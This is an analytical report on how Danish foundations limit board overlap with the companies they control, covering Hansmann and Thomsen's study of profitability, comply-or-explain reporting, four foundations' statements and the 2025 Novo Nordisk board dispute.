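For some years, Danish law required foundations that controlled certain savings banks to share directors with them. From 1988, savings banks organised as cooperatives could convert to listed companies. The cooperative gave its assets to a foundation, which set up a company to run the bank and kept control while selling a minority of the shares. More than half of the foundation's directors also had to sit on the bank's board, and the bank's chair had to sit on the foundation's board.

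*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018), a later version of their study, reports that only 6 of the 17 converted savings banks survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed foundation directors for monitoring the banks badly. In June 2011 parliament reversed the rule, so that a savings bank's board could no longer appoint or make up the majority of the foundation's board, and the bank's chair could no longer chair the foundation. This was stricter than recommendation 2.3.5, which places no limit on a shared chair.

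The government committee on commercial foundations proposed its own rule on overlap the following year. Hansmann and Thomsen regard this as part of the same change of attitude. They also write that parliament knew of their preliminary results when it changed the banking law, so their research helped shape opinion before they published it.

The failures are a useful warning, but they are little evidence of how much harm overlap does. Banks with other kinds of owners also failed in 2008, and the law applied to all the savings bank foundations, so there was no group with separate boards for comparison. Unlike most foundations, these also had no founder whose wishes the directors could try to honour. Hansmann and Thomsen think this may explain part of the poor record.

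### How the study measured distance

Hansmann and Thomsen asked whether, among foundation-owned companies, those with more distant foundations were more profitable. The 2013 paper covers 113 Danish companies and the 2018 manuscript covers 110, both for the years 2003 to 2008. They published the final article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021, under the same title as the manuscript.

The researchers started with a list of about 1,100 foundations and chose those that controlled the largest companies. In 2006 each company had at least 50 employees, assets of DKK 30 million or sales of DKK 40 million. The foundation had to hold more than half the votes, and the study excluded banks and other financial companies. The researchers collected the board and accounting data by hand, for up to five years per company.

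They then gave each company a score for what the 2013 paper calls "managerial distance", meaning how far the foundation is separate from the company it controls. In the 2018 version, the company receives one point for each of the following:

- No more than two people sit on both boards.
- Outside investors own some of the shares, and the shares do not trade on a stock exchange.
- The company's shares trade on a stock exchange.
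- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose.

Under these definitions, a company cannot have both listed and unlisted outside investors, so the highest possible score is five. In the 2013 version, a listed company received two points, one for having outside owners and one for the listing.

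Only the first item concerns overlap, and it differs from the test in the code. A foundation board of three with two overlapping directors gets the point but fails recommendation 2.3.5. A board of nine with four overlapping directors follows the recommendation but gets no point. The two tests agree for boards of five or six, where the code also allows at most two overlapping directors. The average foundation board in the sample had six members, so the difference probably matters little for the typical foundation, but it matters for the largest ones.

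Before the code existed, company directors and executives held a majority of the foundation's board seats in 60 percent of the observations and all of the seats in 39 percent. Most of the foundations in the sample would have had to explain this overlap under the present recommendation.

### Profits at different levels of overlap

Hansmann and Thomsen measured performance mainly by return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of total assets. The average was 5.0 percent. Companies with no more than two shared directors earned 6.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the rest. Hansmann and Thomsen warn against concluding that a foundation could raise profits this much by removing one overlapping director, because companies with separate boards also differed in other ways.

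The table gives more detailed figures from the 2018 version, with the average return for each level of overlap. Each observation is one company in one year.

| Share of foundation directors who are also company directors or executives | Share of observations | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
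| Over 75%, below 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

Companies with a small overlap did far better than the others, and those with no overlap did worst. This fits the idea that a foundation board needs a little inside information and a lot of independence. Hansmann and Thomsen say the best group had one or two overlapping directors. But on an average board of six, two overlapping directors would exceed 25 percent of the board. Staying within that limit with two would require a board of at least eight.

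The averages differ very little on either side of the code's 50 percent line. A foundation that went from three overlapping directors out of five to two would start to follow the recommendation, but it would move only from a group earning 3.9 percent to one earning 4.5 percent. If these averages are any guide, they support a limit of about a quarter, with at least one overlapping director.

These averages are uncertain, though. The 538 observations include up to five years per company, so the group without overlap contains only about eight companies and the best group about seventeen. The averages are also not adjusted for size or industry. A few very profitable listed companies with large, separate foundation boards could account for much of the peak. When Hansmann and Thomsen corrected for the dependence between observations of the same company, the overall differences between the levels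 were only weakly significant, although the best group still stood out.

### Distance and profit after adjusting for other factors

The researchers used regression analysis to estimate how profit varies with the distance score among otherwise similar companies. The 2018 version adjusts for company size, age, industry and year. Return on assets was about 1.1 percentage points higher for each extra point of distance. For a company with assets of DKK 1 billion, this is about DKK 11 million more in profit each year. The 2013 estimate was 1.0 percentage points.

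These estimates concern the whole score, and the evidence for board separation alone is weaker. In 2013, Hansmann and Thomsen used a procedure that adds or removes variables one at a time until only the significant ones remain. Board separation ranked as the most important component, with an estimated effect of a little over two percentage points, but this procedure tends to exaggerate the importance of the variables it keeps. When the researchers entered all six components together in 2018, the estimate fell to about 1.3 points. Its margin of error ran from roughly −0.4 to 2.9, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

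The researchers conclude that the components work together and that no single one drives the result. They may be right, but this makes the study less useful as support for recommendation 2.3.5. A foundation can change the overlap between its boards without listing the company, moving its office or buying a second business, and the study provides only weak evidence about the effect of that change alone.

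The choice of components also matters. In 2013 the researchers first included a seventh, whether the foundation had its own chief executive who did not work for the company, but dropped it because it did not help to predict profit. In the 2018 version, companies whose foundation had its own full-time chief executive earned 2.8 percentage points less than others. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such a person may come to identify with the company and lead the foundation board to do the same. They may be right, but a separate chief executive is an obvious sign of distance, and an index that included it would probably have shown a weaker link with profit.

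The link was clear in the larger half of the 2013 sample but weak or absent among smaller companies. In the 67 companies that a foundation owned outright, it was close to zero, at 0.09 percentage points per point of distance. Perhaps a distant foundation board works well only when outside investors are also watching the company. The evidence offers little support for applying the rule to small, wholly owned companies, which are common among Danish foundations.

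### Does distance cause higher profits?

Even a strong link would not show that distance makes companies more profitable. Success could instead lead to distance, since a successful company can more easily attract outside investors, pay for a separate office and recruit a second set of directors. A third factor, such as an unusually capable founder, could also have produced both a good company and a well-organised foundation.

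Hansmann and Thomsen's main defence is that foundations had not chosen their structures with profit in mind. Few people had thought about the question before the study began, and boards had grown out of family circumstances, the founder's friendships and the wording of old charters. If overlap was largely accidental, companies with separate boards should not have been systematically better to begin with. Their argument, which is based partly on conversations with foundation directors, is plausible for overlap. It is much less plausible for a stock exchange listing, because companies choose to list.

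They also calculated the distance score of 84 companies for 1998, five years before the main period. The 1998 score predicted profits in 2003 to 2008 about as well as the current score did. Profits in 1998 did not predict greater distance later. In the 2018 version, companies with higher profits in 1998 had slightly lower distance scores in the later period, which is the opposite of what one would expect if success led foundations to separate their boards.

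The test is good evidence against simple reverse causation, but weaker evidence against a third factor. Foundation structures change so slowly that the 1998 scores are largely the same as the later ones, so a lasting advantage associated with distance in 1998 would usually still have been associated with it in 2005. Hansmann and Thomsen partly answer this by showing that 1998 profits did not predict later profits, which suggests that the companies' advantages were not so lasting. But one year's profit is a noisy measure, and they acknowledge that a five-year average might have given a different result.

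A stricter test compares each company with itself, before and after its distance score changes. This controls for every lasting difference between companies, including the quality of the founder. When Hansmann and Thomsen ran this test in 2018, the estimated effect fell to 0.06 percentage points. But so few companies had changed their structure that the margin of error was almost two points in either direction. The result is compatible with both no effect and the original estimate of 1.1.

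The most direct evidence for the Committee's argument comes from how often companies replace their chief executives, since an owner who supervises a company properly should be more willing to remove a poor chief executive. In an average year, 6.5 percent of the companies changed chief executive. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.6, and the link was stronger when profits were low. The researchers could not tell dismissals from retirements, and they again used the whole distance score rather than overlap alone. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if distance made foundation boards more willing to act.

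Newer data may not settle what effect separating the boards has. Hansmann and Thomsen expected foundations to choose their structures more deliberately once overlap had become a public issue, and the code has made every foundation board consider overlap each year. A foundation that separates its boards today may also be better run in many other ways, which would make the effect of separation harder to isolate.

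### Evidence from other companies and countries

Research on ordinary companies gives less reason to expect large benefits from independent directors. Hansmann and Thomsen report that US studies have generally found no clear link between the share of independent directors on a board and company performance. The usual explanation is that independent directors are more objective but know less about the business, and these effects cancel out.

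Foundations may be different because their directors, unlike independent directors of ordinary companies, belong to a separate organisation with its own purpose and can replace the company board. US companies may also have already chosen the number of independent directors that suited them, which would hide any effect. But the US results are a reason not to put too much weight on one Danish study of about 110 companies.

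Most other research compares foundation-owned companies with companies that have different owners. These comparisons can show whether foundation ownership works, but not how much overlap a foundation should have. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, reviews this literature and concludes that foundation-owned companies do about as well financially as others. In one study he describes, which covers all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, large ones earned more on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small companies. He also reports that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than others, which could mean patience or weak supervision.

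Block (2020) notes that most studies have found no significant difference in performance between foundation-owned companies and others, and suggests that foundation-owned companies may be too varied for an average to mean much. Board overlap is one of the ways they vary. Such comparisons put a foundation whose board is identical to the company's in the same category, "foundation ownership", as one with a separate board and its own staff.

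A more recent study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), matched listed companies under foundation control with companies of similar size in the same industries, using data from more than 40 countries from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable as those with family or investor owners, and the stock market valued them at least as highly. Several large Danish foundations, including the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped fund the research.

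Schröder and Thomsen also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones. In the earlier Danish sample, listed companies were more profitable, with a return on assets of 10.6 percent compared with 4.2 percent for the rest. The samples are very different, and only 17 of the Danish companies were listed. But the distance score gives companies a point for being listed because the researchers expected listing to make the foundation board focus more on profit. If listing has the opposite effect elsewhere, the score as a whole may not apply well outside Denmark.

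### Profit and loyalty to a purpose

All these studies judge foundations' governance by financial results. This makes sense insofar as the foundation is meant, under most charters, to keep a company healthy and fund grants from its dividends. A company that loses money year after year will eventually undermine both aims. Profit is also easier to compare across companies than the purposes in hundreds of different charters.

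But a profitable company's foundation board can neglect the foundation's purpose. Suppose a company has assets of DKK 1 billion and earns DKK 60 million before interest and tax. Its return on assets is 6 percent whether it pays the foundation DKK 40 million in dividends for medical research or keeps the money to buy a competitor. If directors who sit on both boards always favour the company in such choices, the foundation will have less money for grants, and the figures in these studies will not show it. Return on assets could even rise if the company closed a research site that the founder had wanted it to keep.

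Thomsen makes a similar point in his review. He doubts that accounting profit is the right measure for companies with broader aims, and suggests that productivity or employment might matter more to society. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, he argues that foundation ownership can also improve environmental and social results, but only with exceptional leadership and robust governance. Such results are closer to a public purpose than profit is, but achieving them is not the same as being loyal to a particular charter, which may require something quite different, such as support for basic science or for the founder's descendants.

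Distance might raise profits for two reasons. If distant directors do better because they focus on the company's results, they may focus on them too much and neglect the rest of the charter. If they do better because they identify with the founder, they should be more loyal to the whole charter, even when this costs money. Hansmann and Thomsen favour the second explanation but say they cannot clearly separate the two with their data. Their one measure of charitable commitment, whether the charter includes a general charitable purpose, was not significantly linked to profit after they adjusted for the other components.

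A direct test would compare foundations with different degrees of overlap on decisions where the foundation's purpose and the company's interests conflict, such as how much to pay out in dividends, whether to sell a large block of shares, or whether to keep an unprofitable activity that the charter protects. Dividends would be the easiest place to start because they appear in the accounts every year. Decisions about selling shares or changing the charter are rarer, and outsiders seldom learn which directors supported them.

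## How foundations comply or explain

A foundation whose directors all sit on the company board can still comply with the Danish code if it adequately explains the arrangement. A foundation *follows* a recommendation (*følger*) if it does what the Committee recommends. It *complies* (*efterlever*) if it either follows the recommendation or adequately explains why it does not. In *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse 2025*, the Committee states that departing from a recommendation breaks no rule. The board has chosen another arrangement and given its reasons.

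A foundation's board decides how many recommendations to follow. The Grundfos Foundation, which controls the pump maker Grundfos, writes on its web page *Foundation governance* that it aims to comply with as many recommendations as possible. It probably means "follow", since a board can depart from recommendations and still comply with the whole code if it explains why.

### The yearly statement

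Section 60 of the Commercial Foundations Act requires each foundation board to state how it deals with every recommendation. If the board follows one, it need only say so, although it may add details. If it departs from one, it must answer two questions:

- Why has the board chosen a different arrangement?
- What has it arranged instead?

Suppose the same five people sit on the boards of a foundation and the furniture factory it owns. If they write only that they find this appropriate, they have not explained why they depart from the recommendation or what they do instead. They could explain that the factory has 40 employees and cannot afford a second set of directors. They could add that they hold two separate foundation meetings a year, at which an outside accountant goes through the factory's results.

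Section 77 a of the Financial Statements Act lets the board put the statement in the management review or the notes of the annual report, or on the foundation's website with a precise reference in the annual report. The June 2026 bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, would remove the notes as an option. It would also exempt foundations in liquidation from section 60.

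The Committee offers an optional template for the statement. Spar Nord Fonden's *Redegørelse for god fondsledelse, jf. årsregnskabslovens § 77 a*, from a foundation with ties to the Danish bank Spar Nord, is a completed example for 2025. For each item, the board can write that it follows the recommendation, explain why it departs from it and what it does instead, or mark it as not relevant. The Committee notes in the template that publishing the statement on a website gives the most transparency, because the public can find it more easily there.

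The foundation publishes the statement at the same time as the annual accounts. According to the template, the statement should reflect the foundation's governance when the board presents the accounts, and the board should describe any material changes during the year or afterwards.

### What the foundation authority can demand

Under binding rules in the Act, a subsidiary may not appoint foundation directors, and a foundation's chair or deputy chair may not be a subsidiary's executive. Section 37 of the consolidated text at Retsinformation extends both rules to associated companies and lets the foundation authority make exceptions to the second. If a foundation breaks either rule, the authority can order its management to correct the breach.

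The authority has no such power over recommendation 2.3.5. It cannot order a foundation to reduce the overlap between its boards. Under section 60, it can only order the board to account for how it deals with the recommendations, in four situations:

- The board has not addressed one or more recommendations.
- It has departed from a recommendation without explaining why.
- Its explanation is obviously unfounded or meaningless.
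- It has explained a departure without describing what it does instead.

Only a very poor explanation counts as obviously unfounded or meaningless. For example, a board answers both questions if it writes that full overlap keeps lines of communication short and that the two boards hold four joint meetings a year. The authority would probably have no ground under section 60 to ask for more, even though joint meetings do nothing to create distance between the boards.

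None of the four situations clearly covers a board that wrongly reports that it follows a recommendation. If three of a foundation's six directors also sit on the company's board, the foundation's board may read the wording generously and write "followed". The authority could check, because the Act lets it demand any information it needs for its work and appoint investigators at the foundation's expense. But it would first have to suspect a problem, and since it mostly responds to applications and questions from foundations, it may never compare the two boards' members.

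Auditors may catch the clearest failures. Under the June 2026 bill, a foundation's auditor would have to tell the authority at once about any breach of the Act or the charter, unless it was immaterial. This duty would probably cover a missing statement, but would be unlikely to cover a complete yet unconvincing explanation.

### What the compliance rate measures

The Committee surveys compliance with its code every year. According to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025*, overall compliance was 85 percent in 2024. It was highest among large foundations and had risen over time. The 2024 figure is probably based on statements about 2023, because the article appeared in April 2025, before many foundations had published their statements for 2024.

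If the survey uses the word as the Committee defines it in its template, compliance includes adequately explained departures. The rate is then the sum of two shares:

*compliance rate = share that follow + share that explain adequately*.

A rate of 85 percent would include both foundations that follow the Committee's recommendation and those that explain why they do not. It could mean that 84 percent follow and 1 percent explain, or that 50 percent follow and 35 percent explain, and the boards would look very different in these two cases. The remaining 15 percent would be answers that are missing or inadequate.

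Readers can also learn very little about board overlap from the overall rate. The 2020 edition had 17 recommendations, two fewer than the current one. If the 85 percent is an average across all of them, a typical foundation failed to give an adequate answer to two or three. If every foundation complied with 16 of the recommendations and none complied with 2.3.5, the average would still be 94 percent.

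A separate rate for 2.3.5 would be more useful, but it would depend on how the Committee treated foundations without subsidiaries. If 44 of 100 foundations have subsidiaries and 22 of those comply, the rate is 50 percent among the foundations that the recommendation concerns. It rises to 78 percent if the other 56 also count as complying because they have no company board to overlap with.

These proportions are realistic. *Undersøgelse om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2017) found that 56 percent of the foundations surveyed ran their business directly, without subsidiaries.

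### An earlier survey

The Business Authority's study is also the best earlier evidence of how foundations behaved under the code. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the authority sent a questionnaire to 186 foundations, and 172 answered all or part of it. It reused a sample it had drawn at random, within size groups, for a similar study in 2012. The smallest foundations are under-represented, since only 12 of the 172 had equity below DKK 2 million, compared with 425 of the 1,360 foundations in the country.

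Deloitte analysed the answers and did not tell the authority which foundation gave which answer, so foundations had less reason to make themselves look good than in a public statement.

In 14 percent of the foundations, the board regarded none of its members as independent, down from 16 percent in 2012. In 54 percent, more than half the directors were independent. Such majorities were less common in foundations with subsidiaries (34 of 74, or 46 percent) than in the others (58 of 96, or 60 percent).

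These figures concern independence under recommendation 2.4.1, not overlap, so they cannot show how many foundations followed 2.3.5. The edition then in force recommended at least one independent director on a board of any size, so a foundation whose board had none did not follow 2.4.1 and could comply only by explaining why.

The gap between the code and practice is larger for board evaluation. Recommendation 2.6.1 says the board should evaluate its work every year, which takes little more than an hour of honest discussion. Yet 30 percent of the foundations never did this, and another 16 percent did it every fourth year or less often. At least 46 percent therefore did not follow the recommendation.

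Many boards also had little time to spend on the code. In 23 percent of the foundations, each director spent an average of 1 to 10 hours a year on all board work, including meetings and preparation. In 38 percent, the directors received no fee. Such boards are unlikely to answer every recommendation carefully, and for some, writing "followed" may be the easiest way to complete the form.

About 16 percent of foundations with assets above DKK 85 million (eight foundations) had no independent directors, compared with about 7 percent of those with less than DKK 10 million (three foundations). Although these counts are small, the difference makes the high compliance of large foundations in 2024 harder to interpret. Large foundations may have changed their boards since 2017, but they also have staff and lawyers who can write adequate explanations, which raises the compliance rate without changing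 who sits on the board.

### How four foundations answer on overlap

Foundations differ a great deal in how much they disclose under recommendation 2.3.5.

| Foundation | Statement | Answer on 2.3.5 | Overlap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO Foundation | For 2025 | Follows | 1 of 7 at LEO Pharma, and all 7 at the exempt holding company |
| Carlsberg Foundation | Web page of April 2026 | Follows for Carlsberg A/S, departs for six other subsidiaries | 2 of 5 at Carlsberg A/S, and 5 of 5 at the other six |
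| Spar Nord Fonden | For 2025 | Follows | No figure |
| Elsass Fonden | Undated, on the first edition of the code | Follows | No figure |

All four answers meet the Committee's minimum for reporting that a board follows a recommendation. But only the LEO Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation give figures, which show that boards with different amounts of overlap can both report that they follow it. The Carlsberg Foundation's board of five has two overlapping directors, the most that the code allows. If those two sided with the brewer, the other three would all have to agree to outvote them. The LEO Foundation counts seven directors, six of whom have no seat at LEO Pharma. Those six could lose two votes and still have a majority.

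The LEO Foundation also reports that six of the seven are independent. It does not name the overlapping director in its answer or state whether that person chairs either board. Readers have to look this up in the list of directors on the foundation's website.

On overlap, Spar Nord Fonden says only *Anbefalingen følges* ("the recommendation is followed"). Elsewhere in its statement, the foundation explains that the board of Spar Nord Bank elects one of its own members to the foundation board, so at least one of the foundation's five directors comes from the bank's board. The statement does not make clear whether any of the other four also sit on the bank's board. It is also unclear whether the bank was a subsidiary. If it was only an associated company, recommendation 2.3.5 did not apply to it.

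Spar Nord Fonden was also selling its shares in the bank and had meanwhile reduced its board from eight members to five, which lowers the limit from three overlapping directors to two. The foundation may have been well within the limit throughout, and a figure such as "1 of 5" would have shown whether it was.

Elsass Fonden, which supports people with cerebral palsy, reports that it follows a different recommendation, 2.6.1, but the evaluation it describes is narrower than recommended. Under 2.6.1, the board should evaluate the contributions and results of the whole board, the chair and each director every year. At Elsass Fonden, the chair and deputy chair assess once a year whether the directors have the necessary skills, and the board discusses their conclusion. This assessment doesn't cover what directors contribute or achieve, and the chair takes part in assessing their own skills.

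One could reasonably call this a departure. Readers can disagree with Elsass Fonden's conclusion because the foundation described its procedure. If it had written only "followed", as it did for overlap, nobody outside the foundation could have known what the procedure was.

One weakness in the reporting system is that a foundation must disclose more when it departs from a recommendation than when it follows one. A six-member board with two overlapping directors can report compliance in one word, but with three it must justify the overlap publicly. A board with three therefore has some reason to prefer the more generous reading of the rule, under which an even split is acceptable.

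### The quality of explanations

The Carlsberg Foundation is the only one of the four to report a departure from 2.3.5. On its English web page, the foundation states that the six subsidiaries share its board instead. It does not explain there why it departs from the recommendation, although it also publishes a full report in Danish.

The reason can be guessed from the companies' names. Two are street addresses, Dantes Plads 3 and Ny Kongensgade 20, and another, Carlsbergfondets Forskerboliger, means "the Carlsberg Foundation's researcher housing". If the companies mainly own and manage buildings, a separate board for each would add paperwork and little useful supervision. The explanation would have been complete if it had included a sentence saying this.

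The Carlsberg Foundation's other departure is from recommendation 2.5.1, which says terms should last two to four years. The foundation says its charter sets them at five, which explains both why it departs and what it does instead.

Elsass Fonden's explanations are more uneven. It also departs from 2.5.1, citing its charter and the board's wish for continuity, but it does not say how long its directors' terms are. This seems to fall under the authority's fourth ground for demanding a better answer. The foundation also rejects the Committee's twelve-year limit for independence without giving a reason.

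Its explanation on pay is much better, because the reader learns what the board does and why, and can judge both. The foundation publishes one total for the board and one for the executives, rather than each person's pay, because the board does not think individual figures matter for judging the foundation's work. This view is debatable, especially if a director also earns a large fee from a subsidiary.

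Spar Nord Fonden answers both questions each time it departs from a recommendation. It explains that it has too few independent directors because it wanted continuity and the right skills on the board during the sale of its bank shares. In the meantime, the board is paying particular attention to conflicts of interest, and it aims to return to the recommended number within "a short time horizon". A date would have been better, since a board can repeat such a promise for years. The explanation is otherwise good because it connects the departure to a particular event and describes a temporary safeguard.

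The layout of the form may have helped. Elsass Fonden's older statement has a single column for explanations, and the board sometimes answered only one of the two questions, why or how. The Committee's later template, used by Spar Nord Fonden, has a separate column for each, so a missing answer is easy to see. The change was sensible, but two foundations are too few to show that it worked.

### When the charter is the reason

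The Carlsberg Foundation, Elsass Fonden and Spar Nord Fonden all cite their charters to explain the length of their directors' terms. A board could give the same reason for departing from 2.3.5 if the founder had decided, for example, that the company's directors should also govern the foundation. This is a strong reason because a board must obey its charter.

But it may not be the whole reason, because the board can ask the foundation authority to approve an amendment to the charter. The June 2026 bill sets stricter conditions for changing the charter's purpose or its rules on the use of profits than for changing other provisions, which would normally include a rule on who sits on the board. The authority could approve a change to these other provisions if the change was necessary or expedient and in the foundation's interest.

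A board that cites the charter should therefore state whether it has considered an amendment. The charter is a real obstacle if the authority has refused to amend it, but a board that has never considered applying may simply prefer the present arrangement. Elsass Fonden is fairly open about this, since it mentions both its charter and its wish for continuity.

### Departures at the main business

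None of the four foundations reports a departure from recommendation 2.3.5 at its main business, where an explanation would matter most. Overlap between the boards of a foundation and its main business was common in Hansmann and Thomsen's data from before the code. The overall compliance rate does not show whether many foundations have since separated their boards or many now have a departure to explain.

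A good explanation of board overlap would need to cover more for the foundation's main business than for a company that owns a few buildings. The foundation's board should be able to explain who would notice that the main business's strategy was failing, who would raise the question of replacing its chief executive, and how the board decides on dividends when the business wants to keep the money.

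Suppose five of a foundation's seven directors sit on the board of its only operating company. The foundation could explain that the company is going through a difficult merger and needs directors who know both organisations. It could add that the two directors without company seats lead the foundation's yearly review of the company, with help from an outside consultant, and that the number of shared directors will fall to three after the next election. A reader could check in two years whether the number had fallen.

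This would be much more informative than "followed" from a foundation with three overlapping directors out of seven, which might have no separate review of the company.

### Who acts on a poor explanation

Shareholders in a listed company can vote against directors whose explanations they find weak, but nobody can do this at a foundation. The Committee considers openness especially important for foundations because they own themselves, and wants the public and others with an interest in a foundation to be able to assess it.

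The pressure on a foundation therefore comes mainly from concern for its reputation. This may work well for a foundation behind a famous company, whose statement journalists and politicians might read, but it works less well for a small one. In 2017, 54 percent of the foundations in the Business Authority's study had no website, down from 62 percent in 2012. Few people have a reason to look for a statement from one of these foundations, and those who did had to find its annual report.

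The Committee could make the statements more useful by adding a field to its template for the number of overlapping directors at each operating company and the size of the foundation's own board. Every foundation with a subsidiary already has this information, and an entry could be as short as "2 of 5".

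## The Novo Nordisk dispute of 2025

Lars Rebien Sørensen has chaired both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the drug maker Novo Nordisk since 14 November 2025. He became the company's chair after the two boards disagreed about who should sit on the company board, and seven of its directors left. The foundation reports that it follows recommendation 2.3.5, and it does by most ways of counting the overlap between the boards.

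### Control through Novo Holdings

The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, a holding and investment company that controls Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis. *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital* (Sørensen 2026), a presentation to a foundation conference in March, put the stake in Novo Nordisk at 28.1 percent of the shares and 77.1 percent of the votes. The stake consists mainly of A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as B shares.

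According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, the foundation board acts as Novo Holdings' general meeting and elects its board. Novo Holdings manages the shares in the two companies and chooses two people for each company's board. Before the dispute, shareholders had elected eight of Novo Nordisk's twelve directors. Two of those eight held posts at Novo Holdings, Kasim Kutay as chief executive and Henrik Poulsen, Novo Nordisk's vice chair, as a board member. No member of the foundation's board sat on Novo Nordisk's board.

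Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*, and had chaired both the foundation and Novo Holdings since 2018.

### How the two boards fell out

On 16 May 2025 the company board announced that it would replace its chief executive, after talks between the chairs and vice chairs of the company and the foundation. The foundation supported the decision. Sørensen also joined the company board as an observer, and the foundation planned to nominate him at the general meeting in March 2026 to serve as a director for two to three years. The foundation says it wanted to be closer to the board's discussions because of the company's difficulties in the market.

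The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and announced a restructuring on 10 September. Novo Nordisk had about 78,400 employees that August and 69,505 at the end of the year. In Denmark, the number of positions fell by 4,572, or 13 percent, according to Sørensen.

Sørensen said the foundation fully supported Doustdar and his plans. The disagreement was about who should supervise him. The company board, chaired by Helge Lund, wanted to add a few new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had not reached agreement and that it would call an extraordinary general meeting. Lund explained that the board had taken the foundation's majority of the votes into account. He and Poulsen would not stand for election, and neither would the independent directors Laurence Debroux,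 Andreas Fibig, Sylvie Grégoire, Christina Law and Martin Mackay.

The same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong, who also chairs Novonesis, as vice chair. Sørensen argued that the company's situation was changing too fast to wait for the ordinary general meeting in March. Mikael Dolsten, another candidate, then withdrew. According to Novo Nordisk, the foundation decided to let the new board find a replacement later.

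On 14 November the shareholders elected Sørensen, de Jong, Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels to the board (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Kutay and the four employee-elected directors stayed, so the board had nine members. According to plans that Novo Holdings (2025) published in October, Lars Green, another foundation director, replaced Sørensen as chair of Novo Holdings, and Meelby Jensen became its vice chair.

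Sørensen still chaired both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk in September 2026, according to the foundation's web page *Board*. His one-year term on the foundation board ran to May 2026, so his colleagues have presumably re-elected him since he took the second post. The company's executive team has also continued to change. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026), in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, reported on 4 November that the finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, would leave at the end of the year after 27 years at Novo Nordisk. He was the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce a departure since the spring of 2025.

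### The overlap before and after

Just before the extraordinary general meeting, four of the foundation's ten directors sat on the board of a subsidiary. The same four did so just after it:

- Lars Rebien Sørensen moved from the chair of Novo Holdings to the chair of Novo Nordisk.
- Lars Green was already on the board of Novo Holdings and became its chair.
- Steen Riisgaard was vice chair of Novo Holdings, where he stayed on as an ordinary director, and also chaired New Xellia Group.
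- Nana Bule Sejbæk chaired the Danish Centre for AI Innovation.

Recommendation 2.3.5 allows at most four overlapping members on a board of ten. Sørensen's move did not change the number of overlapping members because he already overlapped through Novo Holdings. The table shows how the count changes if one leaves out Novo Holdings or looks only at Novo Nordisk. The figures for 2016 come from the foundation's own statement.

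| Date | All subsidiaries | Without Novo Holdings | At Novo Nordisk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Just before 14 November 2025 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Just after 14 November 2025 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| September 2026 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Novo Holdings is wholly owned, but it probably does not qualify for the exemption for pure holding companies. It manages investments worth DKK 238 billion and has separate teams for different kinds of investment, so the foundation board has much more to supervise than a block of shares. The foundation does not claim the exemption and includes Novo Holdings in its own count.

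The foundation also counts its three employee-elected directors, none of whom overlapped in 2025. If it left them out, as the LEO Foundation does, four of seven directors would overlap both before and after the meeting, one more than the limit. The foundation would then follow the recommendation only if it treated Novo Holdings as exempt or counted each company separately.

By September 2026 Riisgaard had left the foundation board, and Bule Sejbæk's biography no longer listed the Danish Centre for AI Innovation. Only Sørensen and Green still held overlapping board seats. By the code's measure, the foundation was more separate from its subsidiaries than before the dispute, when the company still had an independent chair.

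### What the foundation reported

In its March 2016 statement, *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse* (also the title of the code), the foundation reported that it followed recommendation 2.3.5 because five of its nine directors had no seat on a subsidiary's board. Two of the other four sat on the board of Novo A/S (now Novo Holdings), and one of them also sat on the board of Xellia Pharmaceuticals. The remaining two were employee-elected directors, one on the board of Novo Nordisk and one on the board of Novozymes (now part of Novonesis).

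In 2016, an employee-elected director was the only person on the boards of both the foundation and Novo Nordisk. At the end of 2025, the only one was the chair of both boards, so the number of shared members was the same.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation again reports that it follows the recommendation for 2025. Its *Statutory report on foundation governance* states that three of the foundation's ten directors sit on a subsidiary's board. The report lists two seats at Novo Holdings, one at New Xellia Group and one at the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, which matches the seats held by Green, Riisgaard and Bule Sejbæk. It omits Sørensen's seat at Novo Nordisk, although it mentions that post a few pages later to explain why he is not independent. With Sørensen included, the correct figure at the end of the year was four directors.

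Two of the foundation's answers on independence also conflict with its annual report. The foundation states that no director has served for more than twelve years, but Riisgaard joined the board in March 2013. It also states that no director has been an executive or senior employee of an important subsidiary in the past three years, but Green was finance chief of Novozymes until the end of 2023.

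None of these errors changes the result, because four overlapping directors are still within the limit and the foundation already classifies both Riisgaard and Green as not independent. The errors look like oversights. But the missing seat is the one most readers would look for, and they could find it only by comparing the answer with other parts of the foundation's reporting.

### The foundation's own stricter rules

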